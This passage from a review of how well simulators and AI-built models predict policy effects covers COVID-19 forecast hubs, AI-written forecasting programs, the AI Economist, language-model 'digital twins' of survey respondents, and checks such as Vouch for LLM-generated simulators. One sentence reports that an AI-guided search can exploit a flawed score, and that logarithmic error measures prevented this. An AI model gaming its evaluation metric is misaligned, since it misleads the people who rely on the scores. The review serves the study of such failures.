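A 95% interval from 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if 150 people die. If 210 die, the score is 100 + (2/0.05) × 10 = 500. Lower scores are better, so a team gains nothing by making its intervals too wide or too narrow. The weighted interval score (WIS) is a weighted average of these scores over all the intervals and the error of the central forecast.

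The hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted models, had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of the individual models did so between 31% and 93% of the time. The ensemble seldom made the best forecast for a given state and week, but it was the only model to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time. An official who has to choose a model in advance would probably prefer that reliability.

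The models did worst when deaths were changing fastest. They generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Combining the models couldn't correct this, because nearly all of them made the same error. Forecasts made four weeks ahead also had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead.

Forecasts for other diseases show the same weakness. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models predicted severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but they peaked in mid-February. The German ensemble was among the best forecasts but didn't consistently beat individual models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently the best for flu in the United States.

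### How often scenarios came true

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected the course of the pandemic over the next three to twelve months. In each round, four to nine teams usually projected the same four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for one uncertain factor with two for another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds released between February 2021 and November 2022.

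Howerton and colleagues asked whether the real value of each factor fell between the two values assumed in the scenarios, for instance whether vaccine uptake was 75% when the scenarios had assumed 70% and 80%. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They had no suitable data for checking assumptions about measures such as masks and distancing. Unexpected virus variants overturned the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, after the scenarios had stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks. The team judged only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week realistic enough for testing the models.

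In those weeks, the ensemble's error was lower than that of a model that assumed no change, by 46% for cases, 39% for hospital admissions and 58% for deaths. Across all the rounds, its 95% intervals contained the recorded number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median individual model. Most individual models' intervals were therefore far too narrow, and an official who had only one model would have had little warning of how wrong it could be.

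The ensemble correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were increasing, which is when a health service most needs to prepare. It missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021, despite realistic assumptions about how easily Delta spread. It did much better on the first Omicron wave, when data from South Africa had already shown what to expect.

Sound models should give their most accurate projections under the most realistic scenarios, but this happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, perhaps because a mistaken assumption about the virus offset an error in the models.

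The hub's projections also helped the United States decide to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages in September 2022. That decision depended on the difference between two scenarios. Suppose the models had projected 30,000 deaths with boosters and 50,000 without, and 32,000 people then died after a booster campaign. The first projection would look accurate, but the projection of 50,000 would remain untested, and so would the claim that boosters saved 20,000 lives. Howerton and colleagues did not assess how well the hub compared interventions.

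### Epidemic models built by AI

Google researchers have used AI to write forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search procedure uses each version's score to decide which to develop further. The researchers tested it on past data from the 2024–25 season, forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. For each period, the system chose a model using data from the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble.

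That advantage came almost entirely from information that the human teams didn't have. Hospitals report some admissions late, so the CDC often revises its figures. If a state first reports 80 admissions and later corrects this to 120, a team forecasting at the time has to start from 80, while a program tested months later starts from 120. Bracher and Funk reanalyzed Google's results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026). Google's model and the ensemble were equally accurate where the latest figure had changed by no more than 1%, but Google's error was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the figure had changed by more than a quarter.

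A live test avoids this problem, and Google's researchers ran one during the 2025–26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles on flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Bracher and Funk, the revised system led the rankings for all three diseases. In September, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that the CDC had found Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions.

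This is strong evidence that AI can write excellent short-term forecasting models. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compared 39 models, and the agency's own ensemble came seventh. But the result covers only one season, and Bracher and Funk warn that rankings can change markedly over time. The CDC ensemble's 95% intervals missed both the sharp rise in flu admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January.

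The search behind Google's models can also exploit a flawed score, like the model exploitation described earlier. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. They also used an automated judge to check that each program stayed faithful to the scientific theory it was meant to implement. But the system succeeded at forecasting admissions under whatever policies were in force. Settings A and B in the worked example above would get identical scores in such a competition as long as schools stayed open.

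Other AI systems build models meant for comparing policies. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiAgent, which uses language models to turn a written scenario into a diagram of compartments and the permitted movements between them. EpiAgent checks the diagram, writes a simulator from it, calibrates the simulator to recorded data and checks the result. Some of these checks are simple and valuable, such as checking that no compartment contains a negative number of people and that nobody disappears from the population.

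Checking the diagram matters because calibration can hide a structural mistake, as in the operating-room example. When the team left out this check, wrong diagrams led to wrong projections in more than 87% of cases. In some other cases, flexible parameters compensated for the error, so a wrong diagram still produced a believable curve.

Datta and colleagues tested how EpiAgent's simulators respond to policy using six scenarios from the Scenario Modeling Hub that combined three booster policies with two levels of viral resistance to immunity. Wider vaccination reduced infections in the simulator, and a more resistant virus increased them. Any reasonable model would get these directions right, but a health ministry also needs to know the size of the effect, such as whether a booster campaign would prevent 5% of infections or 40%. The team also fitted a model to recorded deaths in several places,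 but they did not compare the predicted effect of any intervention with its measured effect.

Checks of this kind could reject a correct result. In the Edinburgh runs of CovidSim, closing schools sometimes increased deaths in the long run. A language model checking the simulator on the assumption that every extra measure saves lives might flag that result as a bug and revise the simulator until the result disappeared.

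*EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system that automates an epidemic study, from reading the literature to writing the paper, for about $1.57. Its developers measured how often it completed its tasks and had human experts and a language model review the results. Reviewers can catch faulty reasoning, but their judgment can't replace the missing measurement of an intervention's effect.

A health ministry could get that measurement from a randomized test like the one suggested earlier for the surgical waiting list, by reopening schools in some randomly chosen districts before others. People who travel between districts would carry infections with them, so the measured difference would be smaller than the effect of reopening schools everywhere. A good model would have to predict this smaller difference as well.

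## Simulated people and economies compared with human experiments

The effect of a tax, like that of a school closure, depends on how people respond to it. To simulate those responses, economists often use an agent-based model, a program that follows individual households and firms and gives each one rules for working, spending or hiring. Totals such as employment and tax revenue result from the agents' interactions, much as epidemics resulted from contacts between CovidSim's simulated people. A weakness of these models is that their rules usually describe how people behaved under past policies.

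### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships found in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, although Ragnar Frisch had made the argument in 1938.

Suppose a country's consultants earn a total of 100 million dollars a year and pay 30% tax. The government cuts the rate to 20% for one year. The consultants send some invoices early to benefit from the lower rate, so they report 115 million that year and 85 million the next. A simulator fitted to the year of the cut will associate a 20% rate with a reported income of 115 million. If an AI system then proposes a permanent cut to 20%, the simulator will predict revenue of 23 million a year, which is 7 million less than at the 30% rate. But the consultants gain nothing by sending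 invoices early when the rate is the same every year, so they will report 100 million and pay 20 million, which is 10 million less than at the 30% rate.

A randomized trial of one-year cuts would also have found that reported income rises by 15%, and that result would have been correct for one-year cuts. The mistake therefore doesn't come from hidden reasons like those that distort hospital records.

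Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's goals and the limits on what they can do. A simulated consultant who compares this year's tax rate with next year's will send invoices early if the cut is temporary but not if it is permanent. If the simulated consultants instead follow a fixed rule, such as "report 15% more when the rate is 20%", the model will get the permanent cut wrong no matter how many consultants it contains.

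### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, let simulated workers learn their own responses to taxes while an AI planner learned which taxes to set. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each tries to maximize a utility that rises with income after tax, C, and falls with labor, L:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

The number η determines how quickly extra income loses its value. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket to maximize a measure of social welfare. Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. The workers therefore adapted to random taxes before the planner's training began.

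In a very simple economy, where economists have a formula for the best tax, the planner arrived at essentially the same tax. *The AI Economist* (2020), the team's first paper, reports that in the larger economy the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, including a schedule based on that formula. The planner's schedule still did well when some workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, much like the consultants above.

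This partly answers Lucas, since the workers respond to a tax they have never faced by working out what is best for them. But they can respond only in ways that the programmers allowed, while real taxpayers can also emigrate, work for cash or hire an accountant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the taxes depends on workers having no other way to respond.

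The ranking also depends on the measure of welfare. One common choice multiplies total income by an equality score between 0 and 1. A tax that gives a total income of 100 and an equality score of 0.6 then has a welfare of 60, while one that gives an income of 80 and an equality score of 0.8 has a welfare of 64. A government that cared more about total income would choose the first tax.

The team also tested a tax schedule from the planner on people, who played a simplified version of the game for money through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The trade-off between equality and productivity was about the same as under the formula's schedule, so the 16% advantage did not carry over even to a game with human players. The planner's schedule did score higher on a measure that gives more weight to low incomes. A companion paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and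 Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls its work a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for real use.

### Language models that play people

A language model can replace the written rules altogether. The researcher describes a person in the prompt and asks what that person would say or do. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier uses, including simulations of vaccine hesitancy, the economy as a whole, and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

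A simulation of people can be right about a group's average, about individuals, or about the effect of an intervention, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For example, suppose 40% of a town's residents support a new tax, and 45% do after reading a leaflet. A simulation that predicts 60% and 65% is wrong about the average by 20 points but exactly right about the leaflet's effect. One that predicts 40% both times gets the initial average right but would lead the town to scrap a leaflet that works. Either could also be wrong about which residents support the tax.

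### Predicting what one person will answer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated each of 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and games, which showed how consistent their own answers and choices were. When the model predicted a survey answer, the team withheld that answer and questions that overlapped with it.

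The table gives results from the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same prediction for everyone (most common answer, or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
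| Model given interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The first version of the study became known for the figure of 85%, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by the people's own consistency. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure in the latest version, where the best simulations score 92%.

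The interviews clearly improved predictions of people's attitudes, but not of their choices in the games. For the games, predicting the average choice for every player would have been as accurate as any of the simulations. What people said about themselves was therefore little help in predicting what they did with money, which is what a finance ministry would mostly want to know.

A larger test gave worse results even for attitudes. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put each person's answers into a prompt to make what they call a digital twin, although nobody updates these twins as the National Academies' definition requires. They then invited the real people back for 19 new studies, with 164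 outcomes that the team had registered in advance, and 1,784 people took part. The measure of accuracy was

1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

The twins scored 0.748, meaning they were off by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers used for the twins therefore added almost nothing to the score. They helped somewhat in telling people apart, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197, which is still weak.

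The two studies' results differ partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects such as hiring by algorithm, where a person's earlier answers may have had little to do with the question. A ministry asking about a tax that nobody has paid yet is in a position more like theirs. The choice of model could also matter, but Peng and colleagues, who mainly used GPT-4.1, tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better.

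### Predicting an average

In the same study, the twins' errors about individuals did not cancel out, so the averages a pollster would rely on were also wrong. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from polling roughly ten real people. Adding more twins would not help, because they share the same error. The twins were more trusting than the people and more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone, so a ministry that consulted them about a health tax would probably have overestimated public support for it. Their answers were also less varied than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

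Pollsters have found similar problems. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A related chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system that came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their result agrees with Pew's, though they have an interest in it because they work with a firm that sells surveys of real people.

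### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Language models have done much better at predicting which messages will change people's answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and everyone then answers the same questions. The team had GPT-4 simulate people in each condition and used the difference between their average answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as good as the forecasts of human judges.

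The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It confirms the strong correlation but also reports that the model systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice the real size. He notes that averaging the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

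As with the robot simulators, a high correlation does not rule out this kind of error, which could lead a health ministry to pay for a campaign that does too little. Halving every prediction would not safely correct this, because the exaggeration varies. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9 when the model was given interviews and surveys, and 8.2 when it was given only demographics. Part of the overestimate comes from dividing each effect by the spread of the answers, which was too small in the simulations. In one of the five experiments, the message had no clear effect on people, but the simulations gave a significant positive effect, a significant negative one or none, depending on what information the model was given about each person.

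Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. With only five experiments, that estimate is imprecise, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.99.

The correlation of 0.85 may overstate how well the model can guide policy. Some of it could come from predicting which kinds of experiment have large effects, whereas a government has to choose among options with the same aim. Megastudies are closer to that choice because they test many interventions against one outcome. The model's correlations were lower on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

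Most of these experiments measured answers to questions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tried to predict the results of experiments that changed something in people's ordinary lives. *The AI interviewer* reports that their predictions were about 78% accurate across 276 field experiments in economics. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the predicted size of an effect would be right 78% of the time. *The AI interviewer* also describes a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Interactions matter to a tax office if, for example, a stern letter makes large firms pay but small ones hide.

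### Experiments that the model has already read

A model can appear to predict an experiment's result because its training data included the published result, a problem called leakage. Peng and colleagues found a likely case when they tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. Testing only the classic version would have made the twins look very lifelike.

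One protection against recall is to test a model on results that can't have been in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall does not explain their main result. The *Nature* version also excludes results that were already online by then. Peng and colleagues got the same protection by running new studies. Without it, it may be impossible to tell whether a model predicted a result or recalled it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reanalyzes the Twin-2K-500 data, including classic tasks, and acknowledges that those tasks may have been in the models' training data.

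The protection is lost as companies release new models. An experiment from 2023 was a fair test of GPT-4, but the training data of a 2026 model may well include reports of it, so each new model has to be tested on new experiments. Even a new experiment can resemble an old one so closely that a model can predict the result from the published literature. That helps in predicting the effect of another reminder letter, but much less with a policy without precedents, which is where a government would most like to have a simulator.

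### From individuals to a society

The experiments above mostly tested people one at a time, but a simulated economy also depends on how people interact. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that built societies out of language models. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, meaning a judgment of whether the agents seemed believable, and in 22 it was the only primary method. In the worst cases, a language model rated its own believability.

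Larooij and Törnberg call validation the central challenge for such simulations. Agent-based models had a poor reputation for validation even before language models arrived, because a model with many adjustable rules can fit almost any data. Critics could still read those rules, however. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes the methods modelers developed in response to the validation problem, such as requiring one model to reproduce several different patterns at once. It also points out that a language model's reasons for a decision lie in weights that nobody can inspect.

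They also complain that researchers often test the wrong thing. Researchers build simulated social networks to learn how changing the ranking of posts would affect users, then validate them by checking whether the posts read like real ones. Realistic posts are no evidence that simulated users would react to a new ranking as people do.

A simulation can model individuals accurately and still get the society wrong. Suppose a way of avoiding a new tax spreads by word of mouth. It will die out if each person who learns it tells 0.9 others on average, but it can spread through the whole country if each tells 1.1. A survey of simulated taxpayers would barely detect that difference, yet the tax's revenue depends on it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check how robust a simulation's results are before drawing conclusions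 from them. Researchers could start by rewording the prompts or changing the model, though a result that doesn't change can still be wrong if all the models share a bias.

### Choosing which policies to try

Simulated people are good enough to help decide which trials to run. Say a tax office has 20 draft reminder letters and can afford to test only a few. Suppose the letters' true effects on payment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the correlation between simulated and true effects is only 0.4. The letter that ranks first in the simulation should still be about 0.75 points better than an average letter. With a correlation of 0.85, it should be about 1.6 points better. The simulation will overstate the winner's effect, both because it exaggerates effects in general and because of the optimizer's curse. But the office will measure the real effect in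 a trial before sending the letter to everyone, so a bad ranking wastes little more than the trial.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Researchers can use simulated participants alone to explore ideas. To confirm an effect, they should combine the simulated results with data from real people and correct for the difference between the two, as robot developers do with paired trials. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise favors using a model's predictions inside a randomized experiment rather than in place of one.

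The saving may be small. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r, the best such correction reduces the number of people needed by a fraction of about r². At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.2, that is 4%, so an experiment that needed 1,000 people would still need 960. At 0.7, it would need 510. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* notes that its efficiency estimates leave out the cost of collecting the profiles. Few ministries would interview thousands of people to save 40 participants, though they might if they could reuse the profiles for years.

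Using a simulation to set a tax rate without a trial would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would have to publish predictions for real policies before anyone tried them, including the size of each effect, and compare them with what people then paid rather than with survey answers. The predictions would have to be accurate across many policies and beat the pooled forecasts of experts, which cost far less than building a simulated economy. For policies whose effects spread from person to person, a government could randomize whole towns instead of individuals. The trials would also have to share the features of the final policy that affect how people respond. For example, even many correct predictions about one-year tax cuts would not show that the simulation was right about a permanent one.

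## Controlled tests of simulators written by language models

Simulated economies are hard to grade because nobody knows exactly how a country would respond to a new tax. Grading is easier when researchers choose a process whose rules they know completely. They have a language model write a simulator of the process, then compare the simulator's predictions with the correct results, including predictions about changes that never happened.

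### How a language model builds a simulator

A simulator has a structure and parameters. In a simulator of hospital beds, the structure includes the wards, the types of patient and the rules for admitting them, while the parameters are numbers such as the average length of stay. *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the structure as code, because the model has broad knowledge of how hospitals and supply chains work. It does not rely on the model for the parameters, because language models are often unreliable at estimating numbers.

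A separate procedure then fits the parameters to recorded data. It either runs an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of values and keeps varying the best ones, or estimates how probable each set of values is given the data. G-Sim compares the fitted simulator with data not used in the fitting and describes the mismatches in a note, for example that the simulator has too many intensive-care patients at weekends. The language model uses the note to revise the code, and the cycle repeats.

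Holt and colleagues tested G-Sim on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital with limited beds. The data came from simulators they had designed by hand, so they knew the true distribution of outcomes. They measured error by how far the simulated outcomes would have to shift to match the true ones. With the second fitting method, G-Sim's error was 0.35 on the epidemic and 5.2 on the hospital. Among simulators learned from data alone, the lowest errors were 3.3 on the epidemic and 199 on the hospital.

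The revision cycle may have contributed little to this. With evolutionary search, the hospital error was 101 with revision and 103 without it, and the epidemic error was 0.41 with revision and 0.47 without it. The choice of fitting method mattered far more for the hospital. The second method also estimates parameter uncertainty, but it assumes the structure is right, so it leaves out the chance that the language model wrote the wrong structure.

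The team also simulated lockdowns, which were absent from the training data. They temporarily cut the infection rate to between 5% and 30% of its normal value in both the true simulator and G-Sim's, and the two infection curves stayed close together. G-Sim's simulator therefore correctly predicted the effect of a given cut in transmission. The test took the size of that cut as an input, but a health ministry would also need to know how large a cut its lockdown would achieve.

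In the hospital test, Holt and colleagues used G-Sim's simulator to choose among 400 combinations of extra beds and starting days for a 20-day lockdown. The best policy in that simulator was 2,500 extra beds and a lockdown from day 15. In the true simulator, the best policy had the same number of beds but a lockdown from day 10. Holt and colleagues call the two policies nearly identical and give their costs as 32,703 and 29,274. But by the paper's formula, the beds and lockdown account for 25,400 of each total. The rest is the number of patients beyond the hospital's capacity, 7,303 under G-Sim's policy and 3,874 under the best one.

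### Queues and factories

A language model asked twice for the same simulator may write two programs that differ in ways that matter. Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, add that simulations often lack a number that would show whether the code is right. They therefore use one language model to describe a diagram of a queue in words and another to turn the description into a structured specification. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, then checks the specification and builds the simulator by fixed rules, so the same specification always gives the same simulator.

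The system produced the expected simulator in 388 of 400 runs on eight diagrams, with nobody correcting the intermediate steps. It did worst on a hand-drawn network with ten service points, where it succeeded in 45 of 50 runs. The automatic checks include whether the probabilities of each route add up to one. If a diagram shows 60% of callers going home and 40% going to a nurse, and a language model swaps the two figures, this check would miss the error because they still add up to one. Monks and colleagues therefore want a person to check the intermediate steps, and warn that a valid specification can still misrepresent the real system.

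Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, criticize how researchers have tested simulators written by language models. In the studies they reviewed, no one set the success criteria before the runs or held back tasks to guard against tuning the method to the test. Most evaluations covered one or two cases, or small queues.

The developers tested the AI agent on their own benchmark of 18 factory tasks, four of which they held back while designing the software it would use. To pass, a simulator had to match a reference simulator to within 5% on output and machine use, and 15% on queue sizes and waiting times. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. Its success rate was 92% on the main tasks and 67% on those held back. Most of the difference came from one task, whose instructions said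 that demand "has doubled". The starting model already included the increase, but Claude doubled demand again in every attempt.

The main tests consisted of 243 attempts, including some by a second model and some with parts of the software removed. Thirty attempts produced a simulator that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Half of these simulators contained the same mistake. The agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but left the operator on duty, so the operator appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%.

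Testing whether each simulator built and ran caught none of the 30 invalid ones. Eight further checks, such as one for items that disappear, flagged 16 of them but also wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid simulators. The researchers wrote these checks after seeing the failures, so checks written in advance would probably catch fewer. None of these checks can reliably detect a simulator that is internally consistent but models a different problem, such as one in which the agent has read minutes as hours.

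Feldkamp and colleagues expect language models to write better code in common languages such as Python than for specialized simulation packages, because the training data contain more examples. The factory results are consistent with this. On six of the tasks, the agent succeeded in all 18 attempts when it wrote Python from scratch and in 15 of 18 when it used the researchers' software. But all three failures came from the operator mistake, which the instructions for the Python version nearly ruled out.

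A reference simulator can be wrong too. The researchers had Claude rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds foundations for offshore wind turbines. Three versions in Python gave between 5.11 and 5.14 working days per foundation, while the published model gave 4.84. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the published model, which reserved the wrong crane during one step. After they corrected the model and the instructions, nine new AI-built simulators all came within 0.4% of the corrected model's result. One of the researchers had helped write the original model and also prepared the instructions, so agents may do worse with less complete instructions.

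### A perfect history and a wrong answer

Few users have a reference simulator, so platforms that generate simulators usually rely on a history check. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail. In one of its examples, every loan applicant spends exactly one day filling in a form. A language model wrote a simulator that reproduced every recorded outcome in four separate periods, and the platform accepted it with a perfect score.

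The program read each applicant's time on the form from the records but ignored it and used a fixed value of one day. When the researchers asked what would happen if an applicant finished the form in one second, the program predicted a time that was a full day too late. It was also wrong about other applicants waiting for the same staff. The history check could not reveal the mistake because the time on the form had never varied in the records. Someone who knows what to test can find this bug because the correct answer follows from the written rules, unlike the missing outcomes in hospital records.

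Machine learning has a similar problem, called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the same source. They repeatedly trained systems for images, language and medical records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as those using altered images or particular groups of patients. A developer who looks only at the ordinary score is in effect choosing at random among these behaviors.

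In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave AI agents descriptions and measurements of physical devices and asked them for simulators. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched the measurements almost to within the noise, including those from five experiments the agent had never seen. But over 20 seconds the simulated motor drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible.

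In such a motor, the same constant links speed to voltage and current to torque, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers, 0.61 and 1.16. Errors in the battery voltage and electrical resistance compensated for the difference, so more measurements of current and speed could not have revealed the mistake, though comparing input power with output power revealed it at once. The model's battery voltage was only about half the true value, which would mislead an engineer who used the model to choose a new battery.

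That was the only such case among 68 models with a motor, but other models also failed when the device changed. The researchers took 19 models that had passed the original test, all of a sled on a spring, and increased the mass or the spring's stiffness by half in both the device and the models. Only six stayed within the permitted error throughout, though most of the others exceeded it only slightly. The measurements had not been varied enough to determine the friction.

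Most of the failures in this study were easier to detect. In 40 of 53 failed runs on the simulated devices, the agent delivered a model whose error was too large even on the data used to fit it. In a follow-up on tasks they had often failed, two of the agents did better when the instructions stated the maximum permitted error. They met it in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine under the original instructions.

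### How Vouch tests the requested change

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues developed Vouch, a software library that decides for each question whether to release a simulator's answer. It checks whether the simulator can handle the kind of change in the question, without using the answer.

A user might ask when a case would have finished if one technician had been unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00 on the first day. A language model turns this question into a structured change that lists the recorded period, the group of workers, the number removed, the hours and the outcome to report. An ordinary program checks the list against the description of the process and rejects impossible requests, such as one for a group of workers that doesn't exist. It can't detect an error if the model misreads the question but still produces a possible request, such as one that starts at 9:00 instead of 8:00.

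Vouch then runs a history check, in which the simulator must exactly reproduce the recorded outcomes for the period that the question concerns. If it does, Vouch runs metamorphic tests, which change an input and check a relation that any correct program must satisfy. These tests don't require knowing the right answer.

For the question about the loan form, Vouch adds an hour to another applicant's time on the form. That applicant's results must change, but nothing before the applicant started the form may change. The faulty program fails because its output stays the same. For the question about the absent technician, Vouch checks that the technician starts no task between 8:00 and 12:00. If a question removes a case, that case must disappear from the results, and nothing before its arrival may change. The researchers wrote tests for each kind of change.

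Vouch also records which tests each program has passed and failed. After a failure, it declines later questions about the same kind of change to the same part of the process. A pass counts only for the recorded period used in the test, so Vouch repeats the tests when someone uses the program on new records or under new rules. It releases an answer only if the program has failed no relevant test and has passed at least one that exercised the changed input.

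### Results for 86 programs

The study used 86 simulators that five language models wrote on three platforms. The first, OTF-Tools, turns a written description and records into a program. The second, DEVS-Gen, plans a simulator's components before writing them. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reports that DEVS-Gen can generate programs with a nearly 100% success rate, but a successfully generated program can still have a bug like the one in the loan simulator. The third platform was a general coding agent, which wrote a simulator and ran it once on an example.

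The simulators covered loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Running the test questions on the programs for the same process gave 9,792 program-question pairs. Some questions described a valid change that had no effect on the outcome, so a checker that rejected every unchanged result would also reject correct answers.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 62 of the programs, which accounted for 7,056 pairs. The table shows how many wrong answers remained under each check.

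| Platform | Programs | Wrong, no added check | Wrong after history check | Wrong after Vouch | Pairs with an answer released by Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTF-Tools | 24 | 243 | 202 | 0 | 70.5% |
| DEVS-Gen | 22 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 78.2% |
| Coding agent | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| All | 62 | 277 | 207 | 5 | 80.1% |

The 277 wrong answers were 4.4% of the answers the programs gave. Randomly declining as many answers as Vouch did would have left about 246 wrong ones. The language model had interpreted the question correctly in all 277 cases, so the faults were in the simulators.

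Most of the errors, 195 of the 277, followed a change in the probability that a case takes a given route. In the benchmark, a recorded random number decides each case's route. If the number is 0.4, the case takes route A when that route's probability is 50%, but route B when the probability falls to 30%. The probabilities never changed in the records, so a program could pass the history check without using them.

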